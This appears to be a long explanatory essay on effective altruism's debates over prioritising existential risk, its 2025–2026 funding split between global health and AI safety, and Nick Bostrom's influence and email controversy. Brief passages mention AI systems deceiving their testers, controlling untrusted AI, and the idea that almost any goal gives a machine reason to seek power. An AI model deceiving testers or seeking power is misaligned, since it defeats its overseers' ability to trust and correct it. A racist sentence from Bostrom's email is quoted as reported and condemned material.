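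Thorstad replied in December 2025 that people can't simply assume a 1% probability. The most valuable versions of the hypothesis combine several bold claims: that existential risk is now 10% or 20% per century, that it will drop by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay low for perhaps a billion years. Countless other stories about the distant future are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. He invents one in which a dictator called Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. Humanity's survival would then be a disaster, but nobody should give that story a 1% probability.

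He also warns longtermists against making this move repeatedly. Multiplying a 1% chance that the danger will pass by a 1% chance of an enormous population and a 1% chance that we ought to gamble on long shots divides the value by a million. In the example above, two more assumptions of this kind would reduce 200v to 0.02v, which is less than the cut was worth without assuming a time of perils.

Chappell replied in the comments that *High risk, low reward* had called the arguments for the hypothesis merely "inconclusive", which isn't enough to rule out a 1% chance. He added that the story about Carol was far less credible. He is right that showing a hypothesis is probably false does not show that it can be ignored. Thorstad later argued that the probability is extremely small, which would be enough if the argument succeeded but is much harder to establish. *Extinction risk and longtermism*,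 another reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either way about humanity surviving for a billion years.

A reader called tobycrisford objected that anyone who thinks a very long future is possible seems to have to believe that the risk in some distant century will be absurdly small, but later withdrew the objection. The risk only has to shrink as humanity survives longer, for example to 2% in the 50th century and 0.1% in the 1,000th. If the risk in each century is one divided by the number of that century, the expected length of the future is infinite in theory, but it grows so slowly that the next billion years add only about 16 centuries. If the risk is half as large at every point, they add thousands of centuries, though nobody could tell the two trends apart today.

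### Taking rough estimates literally

All these calculations rely on figures that are close to guesses. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011), Karnofsky explained why that should worry donors. For example, he compared a new restaurant with three online reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. BeerAdvocate handles this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time, so a beer with three perfect reviews is rated only 3.97.

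Karnofsky treats charities in the same way. Before seeing an estimate of how much good a donation will do, a donor already has some idea of how much good donations usually do, which statisticians call a prior. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the best guess is an average of the two, with each weighted by one over the square of its spread. Take a prior centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and an estimate of 100 with an error of 10:

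(0 × 1/1² + 100 × 1/10²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/10²) = 1/1.01 ≈ 1.

The estimate of 100 shrinks to about 1. With an error of 1, it would have shrunk only to 50.

Often the error is as large as the estimate, because the true value could easily be zero. A larger estimate then counts for less than a smaller one. An estimate of 100 shrinks to about 0.01, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Karnofsky gave this answer both to Pascal's mugging, which Matthews later illustrated with a wizard, and to people who thought the same reasoning obliged donors to support charities working against extinction.

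Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates, but he disputed the bell curve. Some health programmes save as much money as they cost, so there is no upper limit to how much good a dollar can do. The shape of the prior matters a great deal. Suppose charities typically differ by a factor of ten, and a donor sees an estimate that one is 10,000 times as good as usual, with a typical error of a factor of 100. If the bell curve applies to these multiples, the estimate shrinks to about six times as good as usual. Karnofsky's general point still holds, but the charity looks better than average and a bigger claim would count for more, so his answer to Pascal's mugging fails.

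Karnofsky didn't object to maximising expected value as a goal. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in the comments that it might well be the right goal in theory, but writing down probabilities and payoffs was often a bad way to pursue it. Karnofsky also thought that several independent lines of argument for the same conclusion should reduce the discount. So he could make AI risk a priority in 2016 without contradicting what he had written in 2011.

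### Long shots

Some people would refuse to gamble on tiny probabilities even if they trusted the numbers. In the 2022 survey, more members rejected risk neutrality than accepted it.

The probability that a particular donation will prevent an AI catastrophe is certainly tiny, even though the probability of the catastrophe itself isn't, on most of the estimates that members give. If $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing one, then $1,000 buys a chance of about one in 100 billion. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed levels below which people may ignore a probability. Thorstad lists the Marquis de Condorcet's, at around 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel's, at one in a million, and a recent one by Bradley Monton, at about one in two thousand trillion. The $1,000 donation's chance is small enough to ignore under Condorcet's and Borel's levels, but not under Monton's.

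Greaves and MacAskill answer that the test should apply to what society can do, not to what each donor can do. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers that fanatical. The reply is reasonable, because if the test applied to each donor, nobody would contribute to any large project. Thorstad objects that the 1 in 100,000 is only the chance of averting the catastrophe. An astronomical payoff also requires the danger to pass and the population to grow enormously, and multiplying by those probabilities could bring the overall probability below even Monton's threshold.

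### People who may never exist

Bostrom counts a life that never begins as a loss. Many people instead hold what philosophers call a person-affecting view, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people alive at the time, since people who never exist can't be deprived of anything.

Bostrom discussed the person-affecting view in 2003. Sudden extinction would have taken an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He called this a terrible disaster but put it in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, which made preventing it a very important concern, though not a completely dominating one. With eight billion people now alive, the same average loss would total 320 billion years. A 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing it would save an expected 3.2 million years,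 less than a third of what the same $1 billion would save through mosquito nets. The nets therefore come out ahead on a person-affecting view, which they did not under Thorstad's assumption of constant risk.

Bostrom also argued that people alive today might live to benefit from the distant future, if technology to stop ageing arrived in time, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%. But then they would have a reason to want the technology soon, before they died of old age. Someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety, a problem Bostrom took up again in a 2026 paper on timing.

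Other ethical objections don't depend on who exists. Thorstad notes that some people think it simply wrong to take money away from global poverty or racial injustice for the sake of the distant future. Longtermists usually reply that high enough stakes override such duties. This reply requires existential-risk work to do much more good than the alternatives, so any argument that lowers the expected value of that work also weakens the reply.

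### Nobody can see whether it works

In a passage Chappell quotes, Greaves and Christian Tarsney say that trying to influence the far future has "a strong air of intractability". They make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. The effects of most things we do fade or become impossible to predict, but preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened this century makes a difference for as long as humanity survives.

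That explains why success would matter, but it doesn't show that any particular project will succeed. If an organisation spends 20 years trying to prevent extinction and humanity survives, nobody can tell whether the organisation helped. AI safety researchers do get some feedback, since they can measure whether a technique makes a system less likely to deceive its testers. But whether that lowers the chance of extinction remains guesswork, and the work could even make matters worse, as could the technology for deflecting asteroids.

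Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more GiveWell investigated an estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness, the more unwarranted optimism it found. Estimates for existential-risk work can't get the same scrutiny, and there is no reason to think they start out more accurate. He also worried that if donors simply chose the highest expected value, a charity would do best to announce that it was working on the most important problem in the world and publish nothing that might reveal poor progress.

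The philosophers Askell and Neth argue more generally for concentrating on the near term, because we know less about an action's effects the further ahead we look, and at some point we have no idea. Chappell answers that we are uncertain about the distant future but not clueless, since a nuclear war, for example, is much more likely to be bad for it than good. He also argues that a view on which we know nothing gives no advice, so any credence in the view that we know something should guide us. Anthony DiGiovanni disputed this in the comments, arguing that if our honest estimate of an action's effects ranges from very bad to very good, adding a small reason for optimism still leaves the range about that wide.

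### The case without longtermism

Many people in AI safety would say this philosophy is irrelevant because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, shows how strong this case is. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States is worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. Reducing the probability of such a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion might achieve, would be worth more than $30 billion.

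Even Thorstad accepts that some existential-risk work may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today, which requires no assumption about future generations or the time of perils. He also sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

But effective altruists usually weigh AI safety against charities like those that provide bed nets, not against ordinary American safety regulations. Nets save a life for about $5,500, roughly one 1,800th of the $10 million that the US government would pay. A project can therefore be an excellent use of American taxes and still do less good per dollar than nets. For example, if $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving eight billion people, it costs $12,500 per expected life saved, more than twice as much as nets.

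Those two figures are close, given how rough the first one is. If the $1 billion bought a chance of 1 in 30,000 instead, AI safety would roughly match the nets even when measured in years of life, and Greaves and MacAskill offered 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound. Someone who cares only about people now alive can therefore put AI first if they think they know how to reduce the risk more cheaply, and can reasonably choose the nets if they don't. The case for AI safety based on present people is somewhat weaker because some existential catastrophes would leave most people alive but powerless. Without longtermism, the choice depends almost entirely on tractability, which is the question with the worst evidence.

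### Surviving or flourishing

MacAskill rejects the priority while still giving great weight to the distant future. In *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he argues that longtermists have concentrated too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good its future will be. He measures the future by multiplying our chance of surviving this century by the value of the future if we do, expressed as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

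Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a typical surviving future is only 10% as good as it could be, which is close to what he believes. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2%. Making the future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where we survive, a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

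MacAskill and Trammell also argue that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If someone actually prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the future they saved is worth 1.9% on average, rather than the 10% average across both cases.

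Most people don't want to die, so MacAskill expects governments to spend much more on survival as the dangers become obvious. But hardly anyone is asking how to divide the resources of space, what rights digital minds should have, or how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He guesses that these questions are 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival.

If humanity will probably die out within a few centuries anyway, ensuring its survival and improving its long-term future are both worth much less, and by the same proportion. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't affect the comparison between survival and flourishing, but it still weakens the case for prioritizing either over mosquito nets.

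MacAskill says that flourishing and survival deserve roughly similar priority. He also accepts that our special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. His main doubt is whether anybody can do much about flourishing. A single laboratory can pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems or rules for space would require laws and probably treaties. Such work would also take years to show results, and he and Trammell admit that superintelligence might arrive first.

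## Do funders and institutions put existential risk first?

Existential risk did not receive the most money in 2025. Organisations in and around effective altruism gave about half of their money to global health and about 30% to reducing catastrophic risks. The gap has narrowed sharply in 2026 and may have closed, because the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety within the year. Careers advisers and people who attend the movement's leadership meetings favour AI much more strongly than funders have.

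### Global health against AI

Giving What We Can collects figures from more than 70 organisations that raise or distribute money on effective-altruist lines. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before. The breakdown by cause is rough:

| Source of money, 2025 | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
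|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| GiveWell | $490 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone else | $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| All | $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Climate change received about a fifth of the money outside the two largest organisations, and about 5% overall.

In November 2026 AFP quoted Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. Funding figures up to 2025 support this. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts global health at $185 million in 2019 and AI at $40 million, a ratio of more than four to one. By 2025 the ratio was about two to one. Global health received roughly $1 billion that year, while Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and security and to building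 the field. Smaller funders in or near the movement, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, added about $145 million, according to estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026).

The statement looks out of date for 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $352 million in AI commitments in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The year's total for AI could reach $1.5 billion, with over $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, perhaps $350 million from Longview and $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures. Some of that will take years to spend. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

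Funding for global health is growing quickly too. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving has raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. These sums largely overlap, because GiveWell's total includes the grants Coefficient Giving funds. Nobody has published a full count for the year, but funding for the two causes is probably about equal.

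The comparison also depends on whether GiveWell's donors count as effective altruists. About 86,000 people gave through the organisations on Moore's list in 2025, many times the number who have ever answered an EA Survey. 80,000 Hours notes that GiveWell attracts many donors who won't fund any other cause. Without GiveWell's $490 million, catastrophic risks received slightly more than global health in 2025, about $600 million against $550 million.

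### Why one funder backs both

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so the movement's spending depends heavily on the plans of one couple and their advisers. Those plans can change within months. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September the organisation was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

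Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the health money mainly by an expected wave of new donations, from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation and from others. If donors will have much more to give in a few years, they will fund the cheapest ways to save lives then, so it makes sense to fund more of them now and help charities grow. Coefficient Giving has therefore raised the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100.

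AI is a secondary reason for the increase. If advanced AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that poor countries need far less aid, and money set aside for health would do more good if donors spent it before then. The same forecast therefore leads Coefficient Giving both to spend more on AI safety and to buy mosquito nets sooner.

The increase in AI funding may outlast the increase in health funding. Coefficient Giving intends to keep expanding its AI work for as long as it finds projects worth backing, but it calls the GiveWell money a one-off surge. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) repeats that description and promises faster health spending through 2027. If the expected donors don't appear, AI funding could become much larger than health funding.

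Some members think the health increase was a mistake. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Dalva argued that over ten years a donation to work on AI, biosecurity, American democracy or new farming technology would do much more good than one to global health, under a wide range of assumptions. A commenter pointed out in reply that Coefficient Giving has far more than $1 billion left to give, so the GiveWell money may not have reduced funding for anything else.

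### What members and leaders wanted

Spending in 2025 was closer to what members say they want than to what leaders say they want:

| | Longtermist causes or catastrophic risks | Near-term help for people | Near-term help for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved, 2025 | 30% | about 50% | 10% |
| Members' preference, 2024 | 35% | 37% | 24% |
| Leaders' preference, 2024 | 45% | 23% | 24% |

The categories don't match exactly, and the surveys asked about resources in general, which include people's time. Still, the table suggests that funders did not impose existential-risk work on a reluctant membership, at least before 2026, since members would have given it slightly more than it got. Supporters of animal welfare have a stronger complaint, because it received less than half the share that either group wanted.

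The leaders are 25 attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for decision-makers at the movement's community-building organisations. Rethink Priorities ran the survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, and gave attendees 30 minutes to answer it. The shares they proposed for longtermist causes ranged from about 25% to 80%. Among specific causes, they would have given AI 27%, global health 16% and farm animals 15%.

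Attendees of earlier meetings had wanted a smaller share for global health, about 11% at the 2019 Leaders Forum and 9% at a similar meeting in 2020, where they wanted 28% for AI. 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement was actually putting 30% of its money and labour into global poverty and 13% into AI. Comparing this with the 2020 answers, it concluded that global health was the most over-funded cause, though it hoped the other causes would grow rather than global health shrink.

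The forum's guest list changes every time, so these figures don't necessarily show leaders slowly returning to global health. In 2023 the people invited wanted about 65% of the community's work to aim at reducing existential risk. Support is unlikely to have fallen by 20 percentage points in a year, and Rethink Priorities notes that the organisers chose the 2024 guests partly for their knowledge of branding and funding.

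Members of the movement raised the problem of how respondents were selected in 2019, in the comments under *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had drawn up a list of 58 people they saw as shaping the movement's direction. They invited nobody from the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity favoured by GiveWell, because they knew of no one there with both a strong interest in the movement and experience of building it. One commenter counted about half of the respondents in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and found global poverty organisations conspicuously missing. A Centre staff member agreed that the Leaders Forum "did skew longtermist" and that its name might need rethinking.

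The selection wasn't necessarily unfair. Someone who cares most about malaria can join a malaria charity and has little reason to attend meetings about the future of effective altruism, while for years people worried about AI had few other places to go. But as a result, the people who lead the shared institutions favor existential-risk work more than the members those institutions serve.

### Jobs and newcomers

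People working in effective altruism favoured AI long before its funders did. Among those who rated themselves most engaged in 2019, 18% of the work was on AI and 6% on global poverty, although AI received 10% of the funding and global health 44%. Part of the difference arises because AI safety consists mostly of research and policy, which need people who already care about the problem, whereas a donor can buy a million bed nets and leave local health workers to distribute them.

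80,000 Hours tried to combine funding and work into one total by valuing each year of work at $100,000. That put global poverty well ahead, with $198 million to AI's $83 million. The author called the valuation a total guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. On the same figures, AI would overtake global poverty if a year of work were worth more than about $490,000. That sum is no longer outlandish, since Coefficient Giving now competes for staff with AI companies that could pay them millions of dollars a year.

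80,000 Hours, probably the main source of careers advice in the movement, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to research many others. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would now concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its main reasons were that it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and believed there was a short period in which to influence the technology before laws and habits became fixed.

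80,000 Hours would keep its old articles on other causes online but feature them less prominently. Its job board would still list other jobs but hold them to a higher standard. It would do almost no new research into careers outside AI, and it admitted that this would leave those areas more neglected. Biosecurity work could continue where AI made the danger worse. It also said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

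That decision makes sense given what 80,000 Hours believes, but it is a loss for a student who wants advice about careers in malaria control. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described young and new member wrote that the pivot might be justified but that the lack of transparency and consultation was worrying. A movement without elections has no obvious way to consult anyone, and 80,000 Hours had never promised to represent every cause.

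The change could also affect who joins. In the supplementary *EA Survey* of 2023–24, respondents were asked whether they would have got involved if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. While 57% thought they probably would have, almost a third thought they probably wouldn't. If introductions to the movement become mostly about AI, some people who would have put other causes first may never join, and later surveys would then show less doubt even if nobody had changed their mind.

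The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept a broader focus. It runs the EA Global conferences and has taken over Effective Altruism Funds, which lets donors choose between separate funds for causes including animal welfare and the long-term future. Robinson told AFP that AI safety currently gets more emphasis than any other cause, but that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety.

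Many of the leaders surveyed in 2024 seem to agree. They strongly supported bringing people with no interest in effective altruism into AI safety, and having separate student groups for the two at top universities. They leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas, a proposal that had been significantly more popular in 2023. So even leaders who would give AI the largest share of resources generally don't want the movement to serve mainly as a way to recruit people into AI safety.

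### Where people work on other causes

Effective altruists who put another cause ahead of existential risk have many places to work and give. GiveWell's research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, and its malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much money in 2026 as in 2025. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, moved about $180 million in 2025. Giving Green specialises in climate change, the Happier Lives Institute in wellbeing, and Animal Charity Evaluators in animals. National fundraising groups have also grown, and the largest, Effektiv Spenden in the German-speaking countries, raised about $35 million.

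In the *EA Organization Updates thread* (2026), Ambitious Impact was taking applications for two more groups of founders in its Charity Entrepreneurship Program, and Anima International was recruiting an animal campaigner in Denmark. 80,000 Hours itself refers people to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers for careers advice.

These donors have more help choosing between charities than donors worried about AI do. GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators publish detailed comparisons of charities, but according to Moore, only Founders Pledge does this for charities working on AI risk. Other donors to AI safety mostly have to give to a grantmaker and trust its judgement.

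### Can doubters object?

Dissatisfaction with the community's priorities is common, but it isn't most members' main complaint. In *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) analysed a survey of 398 members from December 2023 and January 2024. They invited everyone to give reasons for being dissatisfied with the community, and 304 people did. Of these, 22% named the way the community sets its priorities as a very important reason, and 16% named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Most of the second group are also in the first, so the figures can't be added. The two groups are about 17% and 12% of all respondents.

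Leadership (20%), diversity and fairness (19%) and scandals (18%) bothered nearly as many people. The survey took place about a year after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor. A court later convicted him of fraud. Like the EA Survey, this survey mostly missed people who had already left the movement.

The best-known claim of pressure on critics came in December 2021 from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on existential risk. Their paper *Democratising Risk* argued that the field relied too much on a "techno-utopian" outlook shared by a small and unrepresentative group. In a post about the paper on the EA Forum, they wrote that many effective altruists had read their drafts carefully and disagreed respectfully, but that others had accused them of bad intentions and tried to stop publication. They also said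 senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether this fear of losing funding was justified, but thought it was harming the field either way.

Defenders reply that few movements pay people to attack them. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. Open Philanthropy paid for the superforecasters' sceptical review of Carlsmith's report, and readers of the EA Forum upvoted Nuño Sempere's doubts. Scepticism has not always held back a career, either. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and writes that he at first doubted whether the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought.

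This is good evidence that criticism is allowed but weaker evidence that it is safe, because a prize costs the funder little, while a researcher who loses a grant may have to leave the field. Nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write. Four years later, jenn (2025) was still calling for a more open discussion of who decides how to spend the money, in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. In a comment on the community survey, Moss said that much of the community had historically been extremely deferential to the core organisations and had assumed that they knew what they were doing. If he is right, more people may have kept quiet out of habit than out of fear.

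In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe an AI safety community that prizes openness to inconvenient truths, but they partly attribute the criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture" to its members' shared rationalist background. Members of such a group can argue freely about how likely doom is and still find it hard to take seriously someone who rejects their framing of the question.

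The risk of speaking out also depends on the critic's field. Someone who thinks malaria matters more than AI can work for GiveWell or a large foundation outside the movement, such as Gates or Wellcome, and has little to fear from people who fund AI safety. A researcher who studies existential risk but rejects the usual approach to it, as Cremer and Kemp did, has fewer alternatives. According to estimates in the funder bulletin, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the listed funders' AI safety funding in 2025. That share should fall to about 56% in 2026, mainly because Longview is expanding and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has started to fund the field.

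## How is Nick Bostrom regarded in the movement?

Effective altruists widely credit Nick Bostrom with making human extinction a subject scholars can study, and they still use many of the terms he introduced. They agree much less about Bostrom himself. In January 2023 he published a racist email he had written as a student, together with an apology, and members argued bitterly about the apology and whether he should keep running his institute. In 2026 he dismayed some of his admirers with a paper arguing that people alive today could gain from superintelligence even if it were quite likely to kill them.

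Most of the evidence about his standing comes from posts and comments. They show what members thought and why, but not how many agreed.

### What the movement took from him

Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risk, and his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* argued for putting its prevention first. The later paper describes four kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity could die out, stagnate forever before reaching its technological potential, reach that potential but build a permanently and badly flawed future, or build a good future and then ruin it. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) traces the systematic study of existential risk to Bostrom's papers. Sandberg worked with Bostrom for almost two decades and admits that his history isn't unbiased, but even Bostrom's critics in the movement agree with him on this point.

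Other members have since reworked the idea. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both colleagues of Bostrom's, defined existential catastrophe in terms of how much value we can expect the future to have. Bostrom had required the damage to be permanent. Under the newer definition, a world dictatorship can qualify as soon as it makes a good future much less likely, even if people later overthrow it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also gave the name "existential hope" to the opposite case, in which the future's prospects suddenly turn out to be much better than anyone expected.

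Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) was the first book on existential risk for a wide audience, and it relies less on counting future lives than Bostrom did. Ord also appeals to what we owe earlier generations, who built most of what we have, and to virtues a civilisation can have, such as prudence. A reader who distrusts sums about 10^38 people can still accept those reasons. MacAskill departs further from Bostrom in his work on flourishing, because he doubts that survival deserves the priority Bostrom gave it.

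Two more of Bostrom's ideas became standard in arguments about AI. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very clever machine needn't be a kind one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. Sandberg says that Bostrom and his colleagues were formalising discussions that people worried about AI were already having. Part of Bostrom's contribution was to turn these discussions into arguments that academic philosophers could examine and attack.

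Many critics use Bostrom's terms without accepting his conclusions. Thorstad built much of his case against longtermism on a close reading of *Astronomical Waste*, and most of the counterarguments Grace lists concern gaps in reasoning that Bostrom helped make famous.

### An institute among effective altruists

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from the technology writer James Martin. He says in Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he wanted "brainpower especially", and people willing to work on subjects that had no clear method yet. At first he could pay only three researchers, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement because that was what academic funders would support. They also started the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong later grew.

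The institute is therefore older than the movement. Ord was taking part in the institute's discussions by 2008, a year before he launched Giving What We Can. According to Sandberg, the institute and the movement influenced each other. Effective altruists took up existential risk and began to ask how present actions might shape the very long term, while Bostrom's researchers began to choose topics where their work would make the most difference to what would otherwise happen.

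The two groups also shared projects, buildings and people. Bostrom's researchers and the Centre for Effective Altruism jointly ran the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should handle unprecedented technological risks. In 2021 the institute moved into Trajan House, an Oxford office building it shared with the Centre and other organisations, and staff from all of them ate lunch together. Cotton-Barratt ran a programme at the institute that gave promising young researchers two years to explore. Ben Garfinkel worked in the institute's AI governance group, which left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation.

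Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, began supporting the institute fairly late. Until 2016, the institute got 60% of its funding from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty at the time. The institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but it left a large part of the money unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them altogether.

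### The book

Bostrom started writing a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing, and he eventually published it as a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts, and he hired two researchers to work on technical AI safety while he was writing.

The book probably did more than any of Bostrom's papers to make AI a respectable cause among effective altruists. It helped persuade Karnofsky, although he already knew much of the argument from MIRI. Bostrom had the prestige of an Oxford position and wrote in a form academics were used to.

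Some members already saw him as the spokesman for one wing of the movement. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticised the book in October 2014. A member who welcomed the criticism posted a reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*. The member described Bostrom as representing "one side of EA", the side concerned with existential risk and AI, and said this side deserves more intelligent criticism.

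The book got more criticism in the following years, some of it from Bostrom's own staff, including Garfinkel. Many members now treat the book as a starting point that later writers, such as Carlsmith, have improved on.

### The email and the apology

In the mid-1990s Bostrom was a student in London and sometimes posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of people enthusiastic about future technology. During a 1996 discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes him as going on to say that he had begun to think he wouldn't have much success with most people if he spoke like that, because they would hear it as an expression of hatred. He used a racial slur to spell out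 the hatred they would hear.

Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, because he had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material and he wanted to release it first. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he calls the email disgusting, says it does not represent his views "then or now", and says he had already apologised within 24 hours of sending it. The Daily Beast soon reported the story as an exclusive.

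Bostrom then set out what he did believe, which may have prolonged the argument. He thought it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and basic healthcare leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability, and he listed charities working on the problem to which he had given many thousands of pounds. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, that he had no particular interest in the question, and that he would leave it to others to debate. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, though he favoured letting parents make wide use of genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

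### The Centre's condemnation

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded on 12 January with a one-paragraph statement, which Hashim (2023) posted on the EA Forum as *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*. The Centre began by stating its belief that "all people count equally". It condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and rejected both the racist language and the callous discussion of ideas that had harmed Black people.

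Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected the next day. He said that the Centre hadn't made clear whether it was condemning the email or the apology, and that it had linked to neither. He thought the apology's claims were quite reasonable. He also objected to an organisation professing beliefs on behalf of its staff and a whole movement, and he denied that equality was a core belief of effective altruism. Health economists, for instance, often give priority to saving younger people. Habryka did think that people should count roughly equally in practice, but he treated this as an empirical conclusion, because he expected their capacity for happiness and suffering to vary little.

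Another member, Amber Dawn, replied that he had misread the sentence. Counting people equally means that one person's wellbeing matters no more than another's. An economist who puts a young patient first does so because the young patient has more years to lose, not because the old patient's happiness is less valuable. But a British nationalist who prefers a small benefit for Britons to a large one for foreigners does break the principle. Readers gave her reply 187 points and Habryka's comment 177.

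Dawn was right about what effective altruists usually mean. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism includes the same idea. Without something like it, it would be hard to explain why someone in Oxford should pay for mosquito nets in Malawi. Habryka was also right that the statement was unclear, as the Centre soon admitted.

On 20 January Hashim apologised for several parts of the statement. He had written it as a short quotation for journalists, and now thought posting it on the Forum had been the wrong way to talk to the community. He had meant to condemn the original email, and hadn't realised this might be unclear. He also hadn't meant to suggest that Bostrom rejected the idea that people count equally. He said he agreed with Dawn's reading, and the Centre edited its introductory essay on effective altruism to make that meaning clearer. But he was glad the Centre had said something,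 and he did not withdraw its condemnation of the email.

### What members disagreed about

Hardly anybody defended the email. Members argued mainly about the apology and upvoted posts on both sides. The EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists a critical response by Habiba Banu with 231 points and a supportive one by a member called Cinera with 156. These numbers are a poor guide to the balance of opinion. The Forum's moderators warned at the time that many people had just created accounts to vote and comment, and that people with strong views about race and genetics sometimes voted in groups.

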